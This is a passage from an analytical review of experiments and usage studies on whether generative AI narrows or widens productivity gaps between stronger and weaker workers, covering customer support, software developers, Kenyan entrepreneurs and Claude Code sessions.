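|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | 1.88 | 0.73 |
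| Less | More | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| More | Less | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Less | Less | 0.55 | −0.15 |

*Scores are in standard deviations, relative to the average for less educated participants without AI.*

The final column shows scores on questions that everyone answered without AI immediately after the task. The boss, who had not yet read the email, asked what the root cause was, and two multiple-choice questions tested whether people could read the chart and remember the facts. Among people who got a lot of help, those who spent more time did no better on the task itself, but they scored 0.73 on these questions, while those who hurried scored 0.07.

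People chose how long to spend, so the hurried group may have been less interested or less able. Adjusting for education, age, gender, employment and work experience hardly changed the differences, but it could not account for motivation. The test came straight after the task and concerned the same business problem, so it measured only whether people understood the answer they had just sent. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the effect learning because nobody had to solve a new problem.

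On these questions, the more educated group still led by 0.30 standard deviations among people who had worked alone and by 0.20 among people who had used or been offered the assistant. The gap had shrunk by about three quarters on the assisted task but by only a third here, and that smaller change could be due to chance.

### Gaps that stayed open

In 2024 the online trading company IG Group tested whether AI would let employees do the work of colleagues in other occupations. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 78 employees prepared articles about investing for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts, who normally do this work. Another 26 were marketing specialists, whose work is fairly similar, and 40 were technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists.

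All three occupations used AI and planned the article about equally well, but the technology specialists wrote weaker articles. Out of 5, the plans scored 4.12 for the web analysts, 4.18 for the marketing specialists and 4.05 for the technology specialists. For the finished articles, the web analysts scored 3.96 and the marketing specialists 3.92, while the technology specialists scored 3.42, about 13% lower.

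The researchers attribute this to how closely each occupation's knowledge relates to the task. A plan follows a template, which technical people are used to, while a good article depends on many small choices that are hard to write down as rules. Marketing staff could tell what information they needed from the AI and how to use it. The technology specialists had the same AI but lacked the background to make good use of its suggestions. This resembles Benzell and Myers's model, in which AI takes over one part of a job and people differ mainly in how well they do the other part.

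AI may still have narrowed the gap. The 13% is the difference between groups that all had AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI changed the technology specialists' grades. Software developers would probably have been much further behind if they had written about investing without it. The benchmark is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 web analysts. Regardless of the gap, AI cut planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

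In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) studied how ChatGPT affected the productivity of 1,041 UK workers and, as the first section mentions, found no education gap without AI. The Argentine result therefore applies only to tasks on which schooling matters, the kind that Cruces and colleagues deliberately picked.

In some experiments the stronger participants gained more. Paradis and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on a single complex programming task and estimated that the company's AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Senior engineers seemed to gain more than junior ones. But dividing the engineers by both AI access and seniority leaves an average of only about two dozen per group, so a few unusually fast or slow people could produce this pattern. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Roldan (2024) of a university debating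 competition, in which AI helped the more able participants most, apparently because they used it more effectively.

These exceptions vary too much to support a single explanation, and some are small. But in the cases where AI most clearly narrowed the gap between participants, the assistant could produce most of a good answer by itself, and the participant's main job was to ask for it and hand it in. In the IG Group experiment, people had to add something the AI did not supply, and occupation mattered again.

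### What an assigned task leaves out

Assigned tasks largely remove the adoption margin: almost 98% of the consultants with access to GPT-4 used it at least once.

Time saved is also hard to interpret. Consultants working on the shoe questions had to stay until the time ran out, and the last question was deliberately long, so they used the minutes they saved to do more work on the same task. Boston Consulting Group does not reward finishing ahead of schedule either. In other jobs, people might go home, take on another customer or check their answers. If strong and weak workers use the extra time differently, the gap between them over a week may differ from the gap on a single task.

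A newer problem is that some people no longer want to take part if they might have to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they have lost confidence in a trial of software developers that METR began in August 2025. A growing number of developers were declining to join for this reason, so the researchers believe the trial probably underestimated the speed-up from AI. They had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

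This kind of selection affects estimates of who gains as well as of the average gain. Developers who refuse to work without AI are probably among those who benefit most from it, so if they stay out of the experiment, gains will seem to vary less among developers than they really do.

The November 2026 pilot by METR avoided this problem because everyone had either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to give up AI. The task could also show gains among strong performers, since a program's running time, unlike a grade out of ten, has no top mark that skilled people quickly reach. However, the pilot measures only how much more the newer model helps than the older one, so a developer who gains enormously from both could look the same as one who gains little from either.

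METR would still need to know how well researchers perform without AI to find out whether stronger or weaker ones gained more from the newer model. This is becoming harder to measure as fewer people are willing to work without AI. One alternative is to use records from before the tool arrived, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with support workers.

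## Studies of AI tools introduced inside companies

Studies of company rollouts can show whether weaker workers still benefit from AI months later and whether they have learned anything, which an experiment lasting an hour or two can't. The fullest example is still the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

### Who gained in customer support

The support workers, mostly in offices in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for people who ran small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of it finding out what was wrong. The tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents.

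Each worker had to attend a three-hour online session before using the tool. Only two people ran these sessions, and the company had a limited budget for AI, so access spread slowly. Managers sent members of the same team at different times to avoid disrupting the service. On average, 5% of a team's active workers had the tool in October 2020, and 70% had it by January 2021. People doing the same job in the same office therefore got the tool in different months, which let the researchers compare them.

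Managers chose who went first, and they may have favored people who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers replaced each worker's start date with the date the first person on the team got access. The effects on speed were almost the same, and the gain in problems resolved was larger. A randomized pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results, but the researchers did not know who was in its control group, so they had to compare the pilot users with everyone else who lacked the tool.

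With the tool, workers resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, 15% above the earlier average of 1.97. (The gain was 14% in the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.) Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction stayed the same.

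New workers gained the most, with those in their first month resolving about 0.7 more problems an hour. Workers with more than a year in the job had no detectable gain. New workers without the tool started at about 1.8 problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months.

Managers estimated that bonuses for hitting targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay, so weaker workers may have earned more. But they also said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people hit them. The researchers had no pay data, so they could not check whether the smaller performance gap led to a smaller pay gap.

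### Lower quality among the best workers

The most skilled fifth of support workers handled slightly more chats with the tool, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of them and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Both declines were statistically significant, and the most experienced workers had similar declines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the proposed replies distracted the best workers, or that these workers accepted adequate replies when they could have written better ones. Top workers followed the suggestions about as often as other workers, and they followed more of them over time, even though they gained little.

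A larger and more recent trial, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also found losses among the top workers. It covered 5,940 support workers at Taobao, the shopping platform of China's Alibaba, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Chats took about eight minutes, and workers usually handled two or three at once.

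Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. It raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. These are the effects of having the assistant, and workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. To estimate the effect of using it, the researchers in essence divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. For ratings, this gives 0.042 ÷ 0.228, or about 0.18 points, for a worker who went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat.

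Ni and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The researchers think the assistant disrupted the way the best workers handled several chats at once. When these workers used it, they spent more time in other conversations and replied more slowly in the later stages of each one.

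The size of these effects is doubtful, because drift toward the average may account for part of them. Each worker had only about 37 ratings before the trial, and individual ratings varied so much that luck alone would typically move a worker's average by about 0.3 points. Among bottom-fifth workers with the assistant, the average rating rose by 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost identical to the estimated effect of the AI. But unlucky workers without the assistant would be expected to improve too, and if they did, the estimated effect should be clearly smaller than the raw rise. The estimates also imply that a bottom-fifth worker who used the assistant in every chat would overtake the average top-fifth worker, which is hard to believe. The average effects across all workers are more reliable because they don't depend on sorting workers into fifths.

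### How the tool may have spread good habits

The developer of the tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied trained GPT-3 further on past support chats, labeled with results such as whether the worker solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. These workers tend, for instance, to ask more questions before offering a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. The researchers propose that the tool learned such habits and passed them on through its suggestions. This would also explain why the best workers gained so little, since the tool was suggesting methods they already used.

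To test the idea, the researchers measured how similar the chats of strong and weak workers were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity stayed at 0.55 without the tool and rose to 0.61 with it. For comparison, a worker's own chats from different months scored 0.67. Weaker workers also changed their writing more than stronger ones did.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers point out that customers may have been asking about different things. Another, simpler explanation is that two people who copy from the same source will sound alike whatever it contains. Showing that the tool spread the best workers' habits in particular would require comparing it with a version trained without giving their chats extra weight.

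Workers who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions, either by copying the text or by typing something very similar. Productivity rose 10% among the fifth of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and nearly 25% among the fifth who followed the most. But workers chose how many suggestions to follow, so those who found the tool most useful may have followed more of them.

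The tool may also have worked partly as a reference book. It shortened chats about the two most common topics, payroll and account access, by about 10%, and chats about moderately rare problems by 14%. A worker seldom sees a moderately rare problem, but the tool had enough examples to learn from, and a link to the right document saves the worker a search. Among problems that were equally common overall, the tool saved 15% of the time on those a given worker had met least often and 10% on those the worker had met most often.

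Workers' English also improved, more so in the Philippines than in the United States. Customers became more polite and asked to speak to a supervisor about 25% less often. Weaker workers may have gained in all these ways, but the study can't show how much each contributed to their total gain.

### What happened when the tool failed

The tool sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it with a load test, and almost no chats received suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to test whether workers had learned anything from the tool or only depended on it.

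When the tool was working, chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before workers had it. During outages, they were 15% to 25% shorter. Workers are unlikely to have been faster without the tool than with it, so the larger figure probably reflects the small number of outages or a different mix of chats. The change over time is more informative. Workers with one month of access were hardly faster during an outage than before they got the tool, but those with three months of access were faster.

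Workers who often ignored the tool's suggestions were no faster during outages, even after months of access; only those who followed them closely improved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think workers learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. But people who were keen to learn may also have been more willing to follow suggestions. The researchers could measure only the length of chats during outages, so they don't know whether workers solved as many problems. They grouped the outage results by how closely workers followed the tool, not by skill, so it is unclear whether weaker workers kept more of their gains than stronger ones.

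### Three trials with software developers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company chose at random which developers would get GitHub Copilot first. At that time, Copilot suggested code as developers typed and could do far less than current coding agents. The researchers measured output in pull requests, which are pieces of finished work that developers submit for colleagues to review.

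Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and the share rose to 42.5% only after reminders five months later. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of adopting Copilot from the effect of being offered it, much as Ni and colleagues did. They gave more weight to periods when adoption differed most between developers with and without the offer.

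| Trial | Developers | Change in completed tasks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | 1,521 | +27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture, 2023 | 316 | +18% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer, 2023 | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to 138% |
| All three | 4,867 | +26% | 6% to 46% |

*The intervals are the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.*

The intervals are wide because developers' output varies widely from week to week, and in most weeks they complete no pull requests. The combined figure gives more weight to the more precise trials, so Microsoft's trial gets nearly two thirds of the weight. Accenture ran another trial but abandoned it after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess who had used Copilot in that trial, and they estimated a 39% fall in completed tasks, with a very large margin of error. Including the abandoned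 trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Developers with less than the median tenure completed 39% more tasks with Copilot, compared with 13% for those with longer tenure. The gains were 40% for junior staff and 7% for senior staff. Developers who had completed fewer tasks than the median before the trial gained 33%, compared with 24% for the rest. All three differences suggest that Copilot narrows productivity gaps between developers, but none is statistically significant (p = 0.21, 0.13 and 0.65). The difference by earlier output, the closest of the three measures to baseline performance, is the smallest and least certain.

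The evidence is stronger for the effect of being offered Copilot. In the first 29 weeks, the offer raised output by 15% among newer developers and lowered it by 5% among longer-serving ones, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. These figures reflect both how many developers took up the offer and how much they gained. By the end of the data, 82% of newer developers had tried Copilot, compared with 72% of the others, and newer developers were more likely to keep using it. Some of their advantage may therefore come from using the tool more rather than getting more out of it.

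### Taxi drivers

Non-generative AI can also help less skilled workers most. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied an app that suggested routes where taxi drivers were likely to find passengers. It cut the time drivers spent searching by about 5% on average. Only less skilled drivers gained, presumably because highly skilled drivers already knew where to look, and the productivity gap between the two groups shrank by 14%.

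But many less skilled drivers never used the app, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025). The researchers thought these drivers might be reluctant to adopt new technology. The gap would probably have shrunk further if more of them had used it.

### Why these workplaces favor weaker workers

All these tools help with a narrow set of tasks that experienced workers already do well. At the software company, payroll and account access made up half of all chats, and the best workers had little left to learn about them. On Taobao, company rules fix which solutions a worker may offer, so even a good suggestion could change little beyond the speed and tone of the conversation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their result may not hold where products change quickly, because a tool trained on old chats could promote outdated practices.

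The support tools and Copilot also offered help without being asked, so workers only had to decide whether to accept a suggestion. They didn't have to notice that they needed help or describe the problem well, which the more educated participants in the Argentine experiment did better. On Taobao, the weakest fifth of workers accepted suggestions in 39% of chats and the strongest fifth in 18%. But weaker workers don't always use a tool more, even when they have the most to gain, as the taxi app shows.

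Training a tool on a company's best workers should also narrow the gap between them and their colleagues, who have more to gain from imitating them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because less experienced or less skilled people also seemed to gain more from Copilot, which was trained on publicly available code, and from the taxi app, which predicted demand.

Hiring also affects who gains from AI. The company had already chosen and trained its support workers, so even the weakest could probably tell a sensible reply from an irrelevant one. The technology specialists at IG Group, who had not been hired to write about investing, did not catch up with the web analysts. Hiring can also have the reverse effect, because in Benzell and Myers's model it brings together people with opposite strengths.

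Many of the weaker support workers may also have been weaker only because they were new. By industry estimates, about 60% of contact center workers leave each year, so there are always many beginners. Most would have improved without AI, and the tool helped them improve faster. The same tool might narrow the gap much less in a job where people stay for decades and differ for more lasting reasons.

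### A study that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a well-known study, seemed to show that AI helps the strongest workers most. An MIT economics PhD student posted the paper, about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers, in November 2024. According to The Decoder, it claimed that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents. It also claimed that the best scientists gained most because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

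Two leading MIT economists praised the paper, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. But others raised concerns about the integrity of the research, and MIT conducted a confidential review. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had asked the preprint site arXiv to withdraw the paper and had "no confidence in the veracity of the research".

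The paper's claim about top scientists may be true of some laboratories, but the paper is not evidence for it. Reviews written before May 2025 may count the paper among the studies that found skill amplification.

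## Experiments in which workers choose how to use AI

Two sound experiments have found that AI helps the strongest people most, as the paper that MIT disowned had claimed. In both, researchers randomly chose who got AI and let people decide what to do with its answers.

### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a trial in 2023 with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

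About half of the owners got a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers instructed it to advise Kenyan owners with little money and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. Owners could ask about any business matter, as often as they liked. The others got links to standard business guides, and only one owner mentioned these when describing changes to the business.

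All the owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys beforehand and four over the following two months. The researchers combined these figures into one index and grouped the owners by whether their earlier results were above or below the median.

| Owners | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
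| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | none detectable |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |
| Difference between halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

The average effect combines a gain for the stronger half of owners with a loss for the weaker half, a clear case of skill amplification. The loss is better supported, because the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weaker owners but only that stronger owners "may have benefited" by over 15%.

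Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because the researchers compared weaker owners with and without the assistant, and it would affect both groups alike. However, the figures are based on owners' reports about their own businesses, and two months is a short time to judge a change of strategy.

### Same questions, different decisions

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks. They dropped this explanation from later versions, in which they report that the weaker and stronger halves asked about much the same things.

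The evidence comes from 4,810 messages sent by the 275 owners who used the assistant. The median weaker owner sent 9 messages and the median stronger owner sent 8.5. In both halves, about a fifth of the questions were about new business ideas and about 15% were about farming. An algorithm trained to guess from an owner's questions whether they were in the weaker or stronger half was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did no better when it used the assistant's answers.

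The difference was in what owners did next. In the surveys, owners described recent changes to their businesses in their own words. According to the journal version's appendix, 41% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. It did not have this effect on stronger owners, but those with the assistant used about 20% more rare words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which Otis and colleagues read as a sign of changes that suited the particular business. One internet café owner started renting out gaming accessories, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

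Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at picking out the useful suggestions. Price cuts and advertising cost money, so they reduce profits if they don't bring in enough new customers.

This last step is plausible, but the appendix gives a reason to doubt it. About 55% of stronger owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the share of weaker owners with it, so these tactics can't be bad in themselves. The trial did not test whether they caused the losses. Stronger owners may also have had more cash to spend on new stock or equipment, in which case their advantage came partly from money rather than judgment.

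The assistant had no information about a business except what its owner typed. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests giving such tools an owner's sales data and finances so that they can filter out generic advice. Access to this data, or a stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2023, might protect weaker owners, but this trial can't show by how much.

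### A debating competition

In the debating competition mentioned earlier, AI helped the abler students most. Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, gave randomly selected students AI support while they prepared for a series of one-on-one debates. According to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*, 142 undergraduates in law, economics and business took part over three days.

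Debaters have to use what they prepared against an opponent whose replies they can't predict, so they can't hand in the AI's text, as most users in the Argentine experiment did. That makes the result plausible, although 142 students is a small sample for comparing stronger and weaker groups.

### Developers who were slower with AI

METR's first trial of software developers tested whether people can tell when AI is helping them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes.

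Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models during the trial, which ran from February to June 2025.

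The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

People who can ignore a tool should not be worse off for having it, and in Benzell and Myers's model they never are. These developers probably kept using AI because they thought it was helping. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. The AI struggled with projects that averaged over a million lines and with unwritten knowledge about how the parts fit together.

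AI slowed developers down most on tasks where they rated themselves as experts, but one developer using an unfamiliar tool thought AI had saved three hours. This pattern resembles the customer-support result, in which AI added least for people who already knew what to do. But all 16 developers were highly skilled, so the trial can't show whether weaker developers would have gained more.

The trial also provides little evidence about differences among the 16 developers. About three quarters of them were slower with AI, but each completed only about 15 tasks, so the individual estimates are very uncertain. At first, the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skill with the tool helps. A second developer later told the researchers that they also had that much experience but had misreported it. Including that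 developer's tasks reduced the estimated gain to about zero.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they were too optimistic about all of them. The slowdown from using AI shrank steadily as the time savings they forecast grew, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast savings of a third or more.

Some participants said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they may have been willing to give up some speed for ease.

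AI models have improved greatly since then, and people report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times what it would be without AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest increases in value of any group.

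Much of the reported gain may be real. But the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and nobody knows whether strong and weak workers misjudge it equally. If weaker workers overestimate their gains more, a survey could suggest that AI narrows the gap between them and stronger workers when it doesn't.

### Why the follow-up broke down

METR's second trial included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimates METR (2026) published in February suggest that AI was now saving time, but its researchers have lost confidence in the trial.

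| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much more.

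The trial lost developers who refused to work without AI, and it also lost tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others submitted tasks but did not finish them when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

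The cut in developers' pay probably made them more likely to refuse to join or to hold back particular tasks. METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would give developers less reason to hold back tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect.

### What the missing tasks do to the spread

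When workers withhold tasks from a trial, the estimated average gain falls, and differences between people can disappear from the results. Suppose two developers each have ten tasks that take two hours unaided. AI normally cuts the time by 10%, but the first developer has four tasks that AI can finish in half an hour. With AI, the first developer needs 12.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 36%, and the second needs 18, a saving of 10%. If the first developer withholds those four tasks, the estimated saving will be 10% for both.

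If both developers had four such tasks but only one withheld them, the trial would instead show a large difference between two people who gain equally from AI.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data to see how much variation was left. Across all tasks, AI saved about 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%, but luck probably explains part of it, since it is the highest of many noisy estimates.

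TFD then roughly adjusted for missing tasks and developers. It assumed that half of each were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with large forecast savings, and that the missing developers resembled the one who gained most. Under these assumptions, the average saving would be about 20%. TFD chose them to produce a high figure, not a best guess. The reanalysis doesn't compare each developer's gain with their speed without AI, so it can't show whether the variation in gains narrows or widens the gap between stronger and weaker developers.

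Outside the trial, the range looks much wider. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people spent. The estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures are upper limits, because people tend to use an agent where it helps most. Differences in how selective the seven were about using an agent could also have widened the range.

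### How far task choice explains the clash

Task choice can create a gap between people who are equally good at everything. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. The value of the day's work is

value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests)

AI then halves the time a pull request takes. An engineer whose job requires one document for every pull request can produce 33% more value. An engineer who is free to change the mix will still spend half the day on each, but will write four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each, which is worth 41% more. If AI instead cut the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the gains would be 67% for an engineer who had to keep the old mix and 124% for one who could change it.

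Time saved overstates these gains. In the first case, the freer engineer's new workload would take 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an apparent gain of 50%. In the second case, the apparent gain is 200%. People can truthfully say that AI made them three times as fast even though the value of their work rose by much less, because they now do tasks they would never have bothered with before.

Choice of tasks therefore explains much about METR's second trial and about why people report such large gains. It can't explain the slowdown in the first trial, because the developers listed their tasks before the coin flip. It also doesn't explain the Kenyan result, since weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions but chose differently among the answers.

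Otis and colleagues argue that this choice matters only when the AI's suggestions vary in quality. In most assigned-task experiments, the suggestions were nearly all useful, so weaker workers could accept them without much thought. On the consultants' brand problem, the AI's answer was usually wrong, and people did worse by following it. A shop owner who gets about two dozen suggestions, some good and some harmful, has to decide which to follow.

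Freedom to choose does not by itself produce amplification. Support workers could also accept or ignore any AI suggestion, and the weakest still gained most. But they were replying to one customer with one problem, and they quickly saw whether a reply worked. A shop owner who cuts prices may wait weeks to see whether it worked, and even then can't easily separate the effect of the price cut from that of a slow month.

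The experiments also differ in too many other ways to support a firm conclusion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured problems solved per hour, while Otis and colleagues measured profit and revenue, which depend on money, location and customers as well as skill. A better test would give everyone the same AI and randomly assign them either to do a fixed task or to choose what to work on and which advice to follow. If stronger workers gained more only in the group that could choose, that freedom would be the cause.

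## Usage records and surveys of everyday work

Evidence about AI in everyday work comes from toolmakers' records of user sessions, code that programmers publish, and surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them. These sources cover far more people than any experiment, and some cover the newest tools, but they are better at showing who does well with AI than who gains from it.

### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

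Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the session's task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user.

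The model also judged whether the person had achieved their goal. A success counted as verified if there was hard evidence for it, which could be passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation, or a matching commit (a saved set of changes to the code).

| Outcome of session | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
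| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates, with experts doing only slightly better than intermediates. Anthropic concludes that a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit.

Trouble here means an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. Verified success in troubled sessions rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Judging by freelance prices, the work in experts' troubled sessions was worth about twice as much as the work in novices', so experts probably got stuck on harder problems. Anthropic compared sessions of similar value, but if some of the difference in difficulty remains, the real gap in recovering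 from trouble is larger than the measured one.

Understanding the problem may matter so much because people still make most of the decisions about what to do. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of those about how to carry out the work. A novice's message typically led Claude to take five actions and write 600 words, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

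Occupation mattered much less. Anthropic inferred users' occupations in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and counted a lawyer who built a script to check contracts as a lawyer. Software workers reached verified success in 30% of all their sessions, and people in other occupations in 26%. In sessions that produced code, software workers had at least partial success 89% of the time and others 88%, and each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers on verified success. Managers did slightly better than software workers, possibly because they more often tell Claude that the work is done, which counts as evidence of success.

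People outside software who choose to use a coding agent are probably more technical than their colleagues, and they may attempt easier projects than professional programmers do, so these figures don't mean that any lawyer or manager could do the same.

### Doubts about the ratings

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits from the conclusion that professional knowledge helps people use its agent and is not replaced by it. Its researchers saw only totals for groups of users, not individual transcripts. They compared the model's ratings with automatic logs and with the ratings of a stronger model, which agreed in most sessions. But two AI models can make the same mistake, and Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to serve as a standard.

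A more specific problem is that some signs of expertise are also signs of success. Suppose two people understand a problem equally well and get the same working program. One asks Claude to run the tests and commit the result, and the other closes the window. The first person will probably get a higher expertise rating, because the model rates expertise partly by whether the user asks for checks. That session also counts as a verified success, because it includes passing tests and a commit.

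The looser measures are less affected by this overlap because they don't require hard evidence. Novices still did worse on them, with 23% of their sessions failing to reach even partial success, compared with 8–9% for intermediates and experts. Abandonment is measured partly by an automatic count of lines written, which doesn't depend on the user's phrasing. But the same model decided whether a session had failed, and some users may never have wanted any code. The finding that novices do worse is therefore more convincing than the claim that experts succeed twice as often.

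The difference in how much work each message sets off also shrinks after adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the AI model. Anthropic then found only 9% more actions for each step up the expertise scale. The four steps from novice to expert compound to about 41% more (1.09⁴ = 1.41), whereas the unadjusted figures of 5 and 12 differ by 140%. Much of the raw difference therefore comes from experts doing other kinds of work or using other models.

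The records average fewer than two sessions per person, so the study mostly compares different people. Someone who learns quickly and explains things clearly may get high ratings on every task, and in this study that success would look like an effect of task expertise.

### Experienced developers and Cursor's agent

Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's first trial used, released an agent in November 2024. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, used Cursor's records in a 2025 study of 86,665 developers in 1,000 organizations. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarizes the study.

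Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience, one standard deviation in this group, accepted the agent's code 6% more often. The difference remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, less experienced developers accepted more.

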